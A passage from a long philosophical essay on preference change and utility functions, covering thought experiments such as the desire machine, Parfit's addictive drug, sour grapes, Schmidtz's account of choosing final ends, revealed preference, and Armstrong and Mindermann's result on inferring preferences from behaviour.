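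Zinke still thinks that parents may steer a tone-deaf daughter towards painting. The theory has no rule for distinguishing this case from the machine, so she suggests one, which she calls the Preference Principle: we should satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only if that is impossible. The rule permits the painting lessons and doesn't require the machine. It also restores the importance of higher-order preferences. A widower can't have his wife back, but he may want to go on missing her. His friends can respect that second wish, so by this principle they should do so rather than start by getting rid of it.

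It is hard to say why a preference utilitarian should accept the principle. If satisfaction is the only good, satisfying a preference is worth the same whether the person has had it for years or the machine produced it this morning. The obvious reasons for putting existing preferences first concern the person's autonomy, her identity, or her being the author of what she wants, and none of these fits naturally into the theory. Zinke concludes that preference utilitarianism is at best an incomplete theory of morally good actions. She examines one principle and says she fears most variants would have the same problem, but she doesn't prove that no justification is possible.

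### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit had already used a less drastic example against summative theories. He proposes to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you ample supplies so that you can fulfil it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself, though the desire would become very painful if unfulfilled for an hour. The rest of your day goes on as before. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret it, but this feeling is much weaker than your desire each morning. On a summative theory, the fulfilled desires together outweigh the regret, so he has made your life go better, which Parfit finds implausible.

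One could try to repair the theory by ignoring desires that a person would rather not have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that agony can't be bad for the person in it. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and she would rather not have this desire, since without it the state wouldn't be painful. He prefers to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You globally prefer not to be an addict, both before the first injection and after it, so on this version the drug makes your life worse.

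Heathwood defends summative theories and doubts that Parfit's example is possible. If you badly want something, know that you are getting it, and still want it while it is happening, it is hard to see how you could get no pleasure from it. Parfit's own account of pleasure, on which pleasant experiences are those we want while we have them, seems to rule this out. If taking the drug does give pleasure, wanting it resembles a harmless taste for morning coffee. This is a good reply to Parfit's example, but it is much weaker when applied to the machine, because people will never learn most of the facts that the machine makes them want. Those preferences can therefore be satisfied in Zinke's thin sense without giving anyone any pleasure.

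Appealing to global preferences doesn't rule out the machine either. Parfit's addict still wishes she weren't addicted, but the machine would give its users a global preference for the life they have. A person might therefore globally prefer her old life before plugging in and her new one afterwards.

### Rawls on people who would give up anything

John Rawls objected to the conception of a person that such theories assume. In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), he contrasted his own conception with the utilitarian one. He called the people in the utilitarian conception "bare persons", who are ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties" when this promises a life with more satisfaction overall.

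The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* develops this complaint with a pill that the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined. Arneson is married to Sam, loves his friends and family, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires. In the essay's version, he would then live alone on his savings, happily and obsessively reading about science, more satisfied than he is now. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, he should take the pill and leave Sam. The essay asks whether we can really cherish the people we love if we would give them up for anything that brought us more well-being.

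Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. One possible defence is that lives with such different desires can't be compared. But then, as the essay points out, we would have no reason to prevent the accident, and surely we should at least put the pill out of reach.

Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a "complacency pill" that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. He thinks you would be better off accepting. He also says that he would refuse, and that refusing doesn't seem irrational, because a theory of what is good for a person doesn't by itself determine what it is rational for her to choose. Someone who is only explaining what makes a life go well can give that reply, but a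 preference utilitarian can't give it so easily, because preference utilitarianism requires us to produce as much satisfaction as we can.

### The fox and the grapes

Preferences also change without pills or machines. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. In the title chapter of *Sour grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster argues that the fox raises a problem for all utilitarians. A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is sure he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that unintentionally shifted to fit what the person could get.

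Richard Holton, in his preface to the current edition of Elster (1983), *Sour Grapes*, notes that the fable isn't quite about changing preferences, because the fox comes to believe falsely that the grapes are sour. He could instead have stopped wanting them, or come to want not to eat them, without being mistaken about them. Elster has two objections to a utilitarian who is content with that. The first is that if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, and the theory would give us no guidance. An agent with a constant utility function has the same problem when she chooses for herself. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he can manage without them.

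Elster didn't condemn every attempt to fit wants to the world. He contrasted the fox with people who deliberately shape their own desires, which he called character planning. Stoics and Buddhists do this when they work at acquiring desires that fit the world. The chapter opens with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had seen through the illusion of desire. Instead, the fox has deceived himself about the grapes. Elster later came to think he had expected too much of character planning, because some states can't be reached by aiming at them directly. Trying to be natural makes a person less natural, and most insomniacs sleep worse when they try to sleep.

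### The Stoic case for wanting less

Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, sets out the ancient argument more fully. The Stoics and Epicureans both started from the idea that happiness depends closely on having fulfilled desires. They thought it unwise to keep desires we are unlikely to fulfil, because these bring fear while we wait and disappointment when we fail. Epicurus added that some wants, like an itch, are unpleasant simply to have, and that the absence of unsatisfied wants brings its own pleasure, tranquillity. Epictetus, a Stoic who had been a slave, appealed to freedom, arguing that anyone who can give or withhold what we want is our master.

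None of these arguments is a reason to use the machine. A Stoic gives up wanting fame in order to be calm and free, and a new passion for the date of a dinosaur's death would make her neither calmer nor freer. Her case for wanting less therefore doesn't depend on satisfied preferences being good in themselves. She may already want tranquillity, in which case her plan can be justified on the standard view.

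Breakey argues that critics of adaptive preferences often have in mind something other than a change in preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought abuse was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. Vasanti has resigned herself to the abuse without coming to prefer it, so a utilitarian who counts her preferences can still say that her situation is bad for her. Breakey also limits what an adapted preference can justify. If the fox in the fable sensibly gives up wanting grapes because he can't reach them, we shouldn't force grapes on him. But his reason depended on his circumstances, so it doesn't justify withholding ladders from other foxes.

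### What separates the fox from the Stoic

The fox and the Stoic both change what they want because of what they can't have, and Elster never settled on one way of distinguishing them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds several in his work and rejects each. Elster says that the fox's change is purely causal, but the Stoic's change has causes too. He says that it happens without the fox deciding on it, but so do many harmless changes, such as becoming hungry. He also says that drives shape the fox's preferences, while higher-order preferences shape the Stoic's. Colburn responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but, because of her upbringing, wants to have only obedient desires. If she suppresses her dislike of the dishes, a higher-order preference has shaped a lower one, but this hardly makes her more autonomous.

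Colburn says the difference is covert influence. An influence on a preference is covert if it can explain the preference only while it stays hidden from the person. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream, and they think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learned about the advertisements, they would either find their own reasons for wanting it or start to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realises that he believes it only because he can't reach them. The Stoic, however, can know exactly why she stopped wanting fame and still not want it. Colburn holds that autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and that covert influence undermines the first part.

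Luc Bovens looked instead at the content of the new preference. As Colburn reports his view, a person with an adaptive preference changes her ranking of particular things without rethinking what kinds of thing are desirable. The fox comes to dislike this bunch of grapes but keeps his general views about grapes. In a typical case of character planning, the person can also revise the reasons behind her ranking. Colburn agrees with David Zimmerman that this account misses some cases, because a fox could convince himself of a theory about why red grapes are never worth eating.

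Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences by setting their history aside. In the test that Breakey quotes from him, such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. Breakey's example of Amy shows why this view is attractive. Her parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and being stopped from playing would be a real loss to her. Her preference seems to deserve respect, whatever we think of her parents.

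### What the view must add

Any of these accounts might supply the rule that Zinke was looking for. Colburn's would count against plugging people into the machine secretly or against their will, but it is less clear that it would stop a volunteer. Colburn mentions that someone who fails at open character planning might decide to let an expert change her preferences covertly. Her decision would be open even though the expert's methods weren't, and a person who knowingly chose the machine would be in much the same position. Using Colburn's account to rule out the other cases also means giving up the view's original claim that only satisfaction matters, because it would then matter whether a person decided for herself what to value.

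Bruckner's test is easier for the machine to pass. The machine makes people want whatever is the case, and once they have plugged in, that includes having these preferences. If asked to reflect, they would probably endorse them. We could ask for their endorsement before they plug in, but then we would be giving priority to the preferences they already have. We could instead set standards for good reflection, but we would have to base them on something other than the amount of satisfaction.

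The remaining option is to give priority to existing wants, as Zinke's principle does. The essay on replaceability defends a version of this that does not rely on autonomy. "Preference-affecting" views favour satisfying the preferences people have but are neutral about creating new satisfied ones. They extend a view some philosophers hold in population ethics, that we have reason to make people happy but no reason, for their own sake, to create happy people. On such a view, Arneson's pill frustrates his love for Sam, and his new passion for science can't make up for that. Satisfying the machine's longings about fish and dinosaurs would also add nothing of value.

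This addition stays closest to the original view, because it still measures how well things go by what people want. But it drops the premise that a satisfied preference is good in itself, which made the two ways of satisfying a preference equal. The new premise is that if someone has a preference, it is good to satisfy it. This removes part of Zinke's case for helping the tone-deaf daughter. Her wish to be a pop star will go unsatisfied whatever her parents do, and the satisfaction of a new love of painting would not count in favour of creating it. Her parents would need some other reason, such as her present wish to enjoy her life, or the pain of wanting something she can't have.

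A preference-affecting view must also say which preferences have priority. It could count only the preferences people have now, or also those they will have whatever we choose. If a teenager is sure to want children in ten years, that wish counts only on the second version. The essay sets aside preferences that would exist only if we created them, because if Arneson never takes the pill, nobody will ever have the wants it would produce. A defender of the machine can answer that if Arneson does take the pill, those wants will be as real to him as his love for Sam is now.

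## The view that people can choose their final ends for good reasons

Arneson's pill would give him a passion for science whatever he had cared about before. Most people acquire new wants more slowly, and sometimes they seek them out. Strohmaier and Messerli note in *Preference Change* that decision theory has traditionally posited agents with stable preferences, and that some researchers, especially economists, have treated those preferences as given. Hume's view that reasoning only finds means to ends seems to leave no alternative to treating them this way.

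Schmidtz thinks this conclusion is too hasty. He accepts that choosing rationally is a matter of finding good means to one's ends, but argues that a person can still rationally choose a final end, something she pursues for its own sake. If he is right, people can have good reasons to change their utility functions, and a new function's being easier to maximise might be one.

### Four kinds of ends

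For Schmidtz, an end is anything a person does pursue, whether or not she ought to. Suppose he wakes up wanting to run two miles. His goal could be an end of three familiar kinds:

- A final end, if he wants to run just for the sake of being out running.
- An instrumental end, if he runs in order to be healthy.
- A constitutive end, if he runs because he wants some aerobic exercise. The run doesn't lead to the exercise, because it is the exercise.

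Choosing well among instrumental and constitutive ends is fairly straightforward. Someone who wants exercise can compare going for a run with using his stationary bicycle by asking which is easier on his knees, which takes less time, and whether the noise will bother the neighbours. But a final end serves no further end, so there seems to be nothing to test it against.

Schmidtz's answer depends on a fourth kind of end, the maieutic end, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word refers to midwifery, a metaphor for the way Socrates taught. For example, Kate is a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life, but she wants goals to pursue, and in particular she wants to settle on a career. Eventually she decides on surgery and goes to medical school. Settling on a career was her maieutic end, and she achieved it by acquiring a new end, becoming a surgeon,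 which she may now pursue for its own sake.

Kate may have no ranking of surgery against her other options before she decides. Strohmaier and Messerli count filling such a gap as a change of preference. Expected utility theory allows her to fill it in any consistent way, including with total indifference. Schmidtz's account gives her a reason to avoid total indifference, because she already wants to have goals and indifference would leave her with none.

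### Choosing an end and pursuing it

An obvious objection is that Kate's career can't be a final end, because if she chose medicine as a way of having a career, medicine is only a means to having one.

Schmidtz replies that this confuses the reason for choosing an end with the reason for pursuing it. A final end is, by definition, one that a person pursues for its own sake, however she came to have it and whether or not acquiring it served something else she wanted at the time. Schmidtz, for example, writes partly because he loves writing, but developing that love may have got him a job at a research university, and he may even have known that it would help. If his reason for nurturing the love of writing had to remain his reason for writing, he would have no desire to write after he retired, which he finds implausible.

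A more careful critic might say that to choose something as a final end is to regard it as good in itself, so the grounds for choosing it and for pursuing it must be the same. Schmidtz answers that this is a claim about psychology, which the definitions can't settle. He thinks adopting an end often changes a person's attitude to it. A student might feel ambivalent about every subject she could major in, yet expect that if she studied philosophy she would come to see it as good in itself. That expectation can be her reason for choosing philosophy before she sees it that way.

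The two kinds of reason differ in whether they survive the loss of the original purpose. If Kate practises surgery only for prestige and then stops caring about prestige, she loses her grounds for being a surgeon. Her teenage goal of finding a career also disappears once she settles on one, but her reasons for operating on patients remain. She may go on valuing having a career, but she no longer has to look for one. Schmidtz compares this to a parked car, which is valuable to him all along but which he has to chase only if the parking brake fails on a hill.

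This reply works less well for the broader end of finding things to live for, which Kate can achieve to varying degrees and may never finish achieving. Perhaps everything she does is secretly a means to that end. Schmidtz responds by imagining that her husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, she should now drop her devotion and find a replacement. She can't, because she became devoted to him in particular. The example is persuasive about love, but it doesn't show that people become attached to careers or hobbies in the same way. Schmidtz accepts that some people go on treating their careers as a way to make money or keep busy.

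### Ends that nobody chose

Kate couldn't choose a career if she cared about nothing. Schmidtz agrees with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that someone asking how to live must already care about some things. For most people these include survival and being good at what they do. They didn't choose these ends and don't need a reason to have them, but they would need a reason to give them up. This makes the ends stable enough to use to judge other ends. For example, Kate also enjoys jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends describe her playing as intolerable, so music is unlikely to give her the sense of competence that she gets from surgery.

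People start with some unchosen ends but can later give them up. Schmidtz compares these ends to a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind. People's characters also change as they form habits through their choices.

Often these ends still won't determine a single best choice. Kate may know that life as a surgeon would be very different from life as an astronaut, but be unable to rank the two. Schmidtz compares this to needing a car when no model is clearly best. At some point it is no longer worth waiting, and the rational thing is to pick one. Kate can likewise pick a career and hope to grow into it.

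### The models of reflective rationality

Schmidtz builds three models to show how far this kind of justification can go. In the table, i is an instrumental end, c is a constitutive end, F is a final end, m is a particular maieutic end such as settling on a career, M is the overarching end of finding something to live for, and s is survival. A single arrow means that pursuing or having the first item is a means to the second, and the double arrow means that choosing the first is a means to the second.

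| Model | Chain of justification | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means–end reasoning | i, c → F | The final ends |
| First reflective model | i, c → F ⇒ m → M | Finding something to live for |
| Second reflective model | i, c → F ⇒ m → M → s | Survival |
| Third reflective model | i, c → F ⇒ m → M → s → F | Nothing |

Kate studies anatomy to become a surgeon. Choosing surgery settles her career, which gives her something to live for and so strengthens her will to survive. Surviving allows her to go on being a surgeon.

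The second model could stop at survival because people have that end by nature. Schmidtz goes further because the will to survive varies in strength, partly because of people's own choices, and he thinks it decays if they find nothing to survive for. A person who wants to survive therefore has a reason to find other ends. In his example, Ulysses would tie himself to the mast if he expected the Sirens to take away his desire to live, whereas he would simply plan to eat something else if he expected them to take away his desire for broccoli.

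The third model is circular, but Schmidtz argues that the circle isn't vicious because the links have empirical content. It is a factual question whether people with something to live for are more likely to survive. He doesn't claim that everyone's ends develop this way, and says that a desire for happiness or a dislike of boredom could start the process instead of a desire to survive.

The models don't show that the chosen ends are themselves rational. Schmidtz claims only to have shown how choosing a final end can be rational. A cruel end could give someone just as much to live for as practising surgery could. *The Desire Machine*, an essay on whether satisfied desires make a life go well, raises this problem for theories that test desires only by their coherence. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia, for example, was appropriate given the rest of his desires. The same objection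 applies to a closed circle of ends.

Other philosophers have tried to reason more directly about the content of ends. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* takes from Aristotle the idea that a person should make a guiding end more specific in whatever way best fits all her other ends. Richardson (1994) also argues that people can determine their final ends rationally. Schmidtz resists a related reading of Aristotle, arguing that someone can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to exercise at all. His own account addresses whether to take up an end in the first place.

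A defender of the standard view can accept nearly all of this. Kate judges a change in her preferences by what she already wants, as the patient did when she considered the drug that would make her indifferent. Schmidtz adds that people already want to have something worth wanting.

### Whether ease can be a reason

*The Desire Machine* describes how ease might seem like a good reason to choose a desire. If you could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking, and nothing else favoured one over the other, woodworking would seem the better choice because you are much more likely to satisfy that desire. But if easier desires are better, then desires the world has already satisfied must be best, so you should want whatever actually happens. The essay's machine, like Zinke's, makes people want whatever actually happens, and they lose all motivation to act and sink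 into lethargy.

Schmidtz's account explains why someone could prefer woodworking without also choosing the machine. Kate wants ends that she can reach, but not too easily, because she wants to live for them with some intensity. People who build model ships want the finished ships to be beautiful, but they also want a delicate and intricate task. If a ship took a moment to assemble, there would be no point in building it. A challenge can also be too big. Ending world hunger matters more than coaching children's football, but a person might find the first overwhelming and get a sense of achievement from the second. Making an end easier therefore improves it up to a point, after which making it easier still makes it worse.

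A constant function is well past that point. It scores achieving any end the same as not achieving it, so it would leave Kate nothing to pursue. The tailored function scores one outcome higher, but only after she has acted, so it gives her nothing to aim at beforehand. Kate's wish for something to work towards therefore counts against both functions.

*The Desire Machine* rejects the machine for a different reason. It holds that a desire represents its object as good, and so can fit that object well or badly. A satisfied desire adds more to well-being the better it fits, and a desire for stasis fits poorly. This answer applies even to someone who would love to want nothing, but it requires a standard that doesn't come from what the person wants. Schmidtz's answer doesn't need such a standard, so it gives no reason to a person who neither wants a challenge nor has another desire that would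 lead her to seek one.

People can also have good reason to make their lives easier. Schmidtz says that when people take on so many projects that they race from one to the next, they end up with less to live for. Someone in that position has a good reason to give up some of her ends so that she can pursue the others properly, but this reason doesn't justify giving up all of them.

Being easily satisfied can also hide a loss. Schmidtz imagines a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything else. His choices have made him someone who is completely satisfied with them, but he might have had more to live for if he had chosen differently. Schmidtz is cautious about such judgements. For example, the mathematician Paul Erdős had no home, job or hobbies, but he lived to 83 and published around 1,500 papers.

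Difficulty counts in favour of an end only when the activity is part of what the person wants. Frankfurt thinks a life spent pressing a button that did a great deal of good would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good through complex and varied activity. But if someone needs the help, pressing the button is plainly better than helping them the hard way. The patient doesn't want her recovery to be a challenge, and the walker just wants to stay dry.

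### Goals that people adopt in games

In games, the activity is often most of what people want. Schmidtz cites a remark by the philosopher Sarah Broadie that people enjoy doing things well so much that they set themselves trivial ends for the satisfaction of achieving them. This motive is central to Bernard Suits's definition of a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, try to get a ball into a hole, but they accept rules that forbid the most efficient method, carrying it there, because without those rules they couldn't play golf.

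Ease is not always a good reason for choosing a goal. A golf club would not improve the game by making the holes ten feet wide, or by giving every player the same perfect score, which would be like adopting a constant utility function. If every score were the same, golfers would have no reason to practise, and most would probably stop playing. Golfers do sometimes make games easier, as with handicaps for weaker players, but usually to keep the contest interesting.

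C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), distinguishes achievement play, in which people play because they value winning, from striving play, in which they take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Party games such as Twister are good evidence that striving play exists. Much of the fun is in falling over, but a fall is funny only if the player was trying to stay up. Players therefore have to try to win, even though they may have more fun if they lose.

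This is close to Schmidtz's distinction between choosing and pursuing. A player chooses the goal because she wants an absorbing struggle, then concentrates on winning. But a game goal may not be a full final end. Kate's career stopped depending on her teenage wish to find one, whereas a striving player who stops enjoying the struggle may see no reason to finish the match, and by the next morning she may not care who won. Games show that people sometimes adopt goals for their difficulty, but they are weaker evidence that such goals come to matter independently of the reason for adopting them.

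### Whether anyone can desire at will

A sceptic could accept Kate's reasons for wanting new ends but still deny that she can act on them. It seems that nobody can start wanting something simply by deciding to.

Elijah Millgram used this apparent fact against instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning is only about means to ends. His book *Practical Induction* (1997) argues against the claim that a desire by itself gives someone a reason to act. *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* (Shemmer 2005) summarises his argument roughly as follows. If desires needed no justification from anything else, people could rationally desire whatever they liked, whenever they liked. They can't, so desires must depend on something further, as beliefs depend on evidence. For Millgram, feelings of pleasure are the best guide to whether something is desirable, and a desire only passes on a reason that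 comes from elsewhere.

The argument works only if the impossibility is more than a quirk of human psychology. Millgram therefore imagines a pill that would remove any physical obstacle by producing a desire on demand. He says that a desire is partly something a person thinks she should act on. If the pill gave her an urge that she thought it crazy to act on, the urge wouldn't be a real desire. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, adds that on Millgram's view, wanting to have a desire can lead her to seek it out indirectly, but can't supply the grounds that the desire needs.

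Sydney Shoemaker replied that if people could change their taste for broccoli at will, they could also change their desire to eat it at will, so the obstacle is only empirical. Shemmer thinks this concedes too much, since the desire would still depend on the taste. He replies instead that if the pill produces a real desire, that desire gives a reason for action. If it doesn't, the pill is faulty, and its failure isn't evidence about whether people can create desires in some other way. He considers desiring at will another kind of action open to a rational agent.

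*Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason* (2004) goes further, holding that the usual assumption against desiring at will has little support. It discusses Hume's two farmers, whose crops ripen on different days. Both would gain from helping each other, but whoever is helped first will have no desire to return the help, so neither helps. The dilemma depends on the assumption that people can't directly control their desires, because a farmer who could make himself want to repay the favour would have a way out.

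Schmidtz doesn't need to win this dispute, because he doesn't think Kate makes herself love surgery by an act of will. He says that people often settle on an end partly through habit, and that they come to love someone by growing into a commitment step by step. Kate can decide to enrol in medical school, and she needs only a reasonable expectation that she will come to care about the work. This is close to what Elster called character planning. The account also covers ends that people acquire without choosing them, since acquiring such an end can still serve a purpose.

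Millgram's argument still raises a problem for some ways Kate's commitment could grow. He thinks people learn what to care about from experience, and Buckareff illustrates this with a drinker who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. If Kate comes to care about surgery because she finds it absorbing, Millgram should have no objection. But Schmidtz also says that people grow into their choices partly through force of habit and the drive to resolve cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes). If Kate values surgery only because she has given it ten years and can't bear to think she wasted them, her desire has no better grounds than a desire produced by a pill. She would also resemble the fox, who could believe the grapes were sour only while he didn't know why he believed it.

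Buckareff raises a doubt about Millgram's view that fits fairly well with Schmidtz's. The drinker may only be predicting that he will enjoy the next pint, and may want it because he already desires enjoyment. Millgram answers that in unfamiliar situations people have no existing desire general enough to connect with what they learn. The end of finding something to live for seems general enough, and Schmidtz thinks it may be one that nobody has to choose. But he also says that it pushes Kate to make choices without guiding them as her goal of becoming a surgeon does. She may still need experience to learn which career to want.

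If Millgram is right, nobody can adopt a constant function just by deciding to, and someone who wanted one would need a drug or years of training. If Shemmer is right, a person might be able to adopt one by deciding to, but she would still have to choose whether to do it. Shemmer expects people's rational capacities to limit how often they would use this power, much as they limit which existing desires people act on. So even if Kate could decide to stop wanting anything, her wish for something to work towards would be a reason not to.

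## The view that a utility function only encodes choices

Schmidtz explains Kate's choices by what she wants: a career, a challenge, something to live for. Many economists prefer to leave such wants out of their theories. For them, a utility function summarises what a person chooses, or would choose, without any claim about the mental states behind those choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) call this view behaviourism and defend the opposite view, mentalism, which holds that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, though neither can be observed directly.

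If the walker's preferences are nothing more than her choices, the constant function is wrong only if it conflicts with something she does. It is hard to think of anything she could do that would conflict with it, so the standard objection, that the function misdescribes her preferences, is hard to defend on this view.

### What economists gained

Paul Samuelson introduced this approach, known as revealed preference, in 1938. Economists then used utility functions to explain what people bought, but nobody could measure those functions with much confidence. Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. As long as her preferences stay the same, she should never buy the second when she can afford the first.

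Suppose basket A holds four apples and one loaf, and basket B holds one apple and four loaves. In the first week apples cost £2 and loaves £1, so A costs £9 and B costs £6. A shopper buys A. In the second week the prices swap, so A costs £6 and B costs £9, and she buys B. Each week she turns down a basket that would have left her £3 to spend on more food. If she always prefers more food to less, her first purchase implies u(A) > u(B) and her second implies u(B) > u(A), so no utility function fits both.

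Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, for any finite record of prices and purchases, some increasing utility function fits every purchase if and only if the record contains no circle like this one, of any length. An increasing function gives a higher number to having more goods. Without this restriction the test could never fail, because a constant function would fit every record, including this shopper's.

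So revealed preference lets an economist check a claim about utility without asking the shopper anything. To predict how a tax will affect bread sales, an economist also needn't know whether people buy bread for pleasure, out of habit or for their children. But the test assumes that the shopper's tastes stay the same. If she got tired of apples between the two weeks, both purchases make sense, and an economist can't tell from the record whether she did.

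Dietrich and List criticise a particularly strict version of behaviourism, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that theories implying the same choices are the same theory. Psychologists and linguists once worked under similar restrictions, but largely gave them up after Noam Chomsky criticised the psychologist B. F. Skinner in 1959. Children learning to talk hardly ever make certain kinds of grammatical mistake, which is difficult to explain if they learn only by trial and error.

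### Three days with an umbrella

A short record of choices shows the difficulty for behaviourism. The walker from the earlier example has utilities of 10 for staying dry without carrying an umbrella, 5 for staying dry while carrying one, and 0 for getting wet. Each morning she hears the chance of rain. Taking the umbrella always scores 5, and leaving it scores 10 times the chance of a dry day, so she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above a half. The table shows what she does on three days. Its last three columns give the score for taking the umbrella, then the score for leaving it, separated by a slash.

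| Day | Chance of rain | What she does | Original function | Constant function | Tailored function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 | Takes it | 5 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | Leaves it | 5 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Wednesday | 0.8 | Leaves it | 5 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Thursday | 0.6 | Not yet known | 5 / 4 | 1 / 1 | Not yet known |

There are eight ways to take or leave an umbrella over three days. The original function allows only one: take, leave, take. That matches her choices on Monday and Tuesday but not on Wednesday. The function also predicts that she will take the umbrella on Thursday.

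The constant function allows all eight, since it makes any behaviour optimal. It also allows either choice on Thursday, so neither choice could prove it wrong, and it doesn't help predict which one the agent will make.

The tailored function fits all three days exactly, but we had to watch her before we could write it down. We can extend it to Thursday by giving 1 either to taking the umbrella or to leaving it, and both versions fit her record equally well. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about any history of behaviour, since an agent could always have a function that ranks that history above all others.

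Behaviourists might hope to avoid both functions by finding an ordinary one that fits the walker better. But if we keep to her three outcomes, there isn't one. Write f for the utility of being dry and free, e for dry and encumbered, and w for wet. If each choice was at least as good as the alternative, then:

- Monday: e ≥ 0.4f + 0.6w
- Tuesday: 0.8f + 0.2w ≥ e
- Wednesday: 0.2f + 0.8w ≥ e

Monday and Tuesday imply that f ≥ w. Monday and Wednesday imply that w ≥ f. So f and w are equal, and Monday and Tuesday then imply that e equals both. Only a constant function fits all three days.

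So behaviourists who recognise only these outcomes must conclude either that the walker doesn't mind getting wet or that no utility function describes her. If they can add any detail they like to the outcomes, the tailored function fits her perfectly. None of these is a plausible account of someone who may just have misread Wednesday's forecast.

### Deciding what counts as an outcome

Sometimes describing the outcomes in more detail does make sense of a person's choices, as it did when Emily kept the red mug. Dietrich and List discuss another example, from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who can choose between a large, a medium and a small apple politely takes the medium one. When the large apple isn't on offer, he takes the small one. If we describe the outcomes only by the size of the apple, he ranks medium above small and small above medium. If we also include whether he took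 the biggest apple on offer, his choices are consistent, because he likes bigger apples but cares more about not being greedy.

However, the same method can make any behaviour count as consistent. If "leaving the umbrella on a Wednesday" can be part of an outcome, the walker's record is consistent too. Someone who trades in circles in a money pump can also be consistent, if she values that exact series of trades. As we add detail to the outcomes, the theory rules out less behaviour, and eventually it rules out none.

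One repair is to settle the list of outcomes before looking at the choices, as economists do when they describe each purchase as a basket of goods. This rules out the tailored function, which relies on detail that the theorist adds afterwards. It doesn't rule out the constant function, which needs no detail, so economists must also assume, for example, that people want more goods. A fixed list can also leave out something a person cares about. For example, if the list mentions only the sizes of the apples, the polite guest will look irrational.

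The philosopher John Broome suggested a rule for drawing up the list. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the biggest apple may be rude, so a guest can reasonably care whether an apple is the biggest, and taking it counts as a different outcome when it is. Getting wet on a Wednesday is ordinarily no worse than getting wet on a Monday, so these count as the same outcome. Both answers are sensible, but to use the rule we have to judge which preferences are rational, and we can't learn that from choices alone. Hume would reject the rule, because he thought a preference could be contrary to reason only if it rested on a false belief.

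### Whether simplicity can decide

Another repair is to prefer simple functions. The tailored function for three days is a list of three acts, and for a thousand days it would usually be about as long as the record. The original function has only three numbers, however long the record gets. Simplicity therefore seems to favour the original function over the tailored one, but it favours the constant function even more, because that has only one number. A fair comparison also has to count the complexity of whatever turns each function into behaviour.

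Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made this comparison in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which asks whether a machine could learn what people value from their behaviour, given that people make systematic mistakes. They split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. The policy specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assumed that the machine is given the whole policy.

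Even then, many pairs fit the walker's three days. The table shows four of them, with utilities listed in the order dry and free, dry and encumbered, wet.

| Her values | How she turns them into acts | What Wednesday was |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Picks the highest expected utility, but misreads 0.8 as 0.08 | A mistake |
| −10, −5, 0 | Picks the lowest expected utility, with the same misreading | A mistake that happened to suit her |
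| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule: take, leave, leave | Neither good nor bad for her |
| 1 for each act she took, 0 for the alternative | Picks the highest number | Exactly what she wanted |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. They call this the indifferent planner.

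They pair the indifferent planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The zero function doesn't explain the behaviour as maximisation, because all the information about what the walker does is in the planner. The tailored reward function, by contrast, contains the whole policy, and its planner just picks the act with the highest immediate reward.

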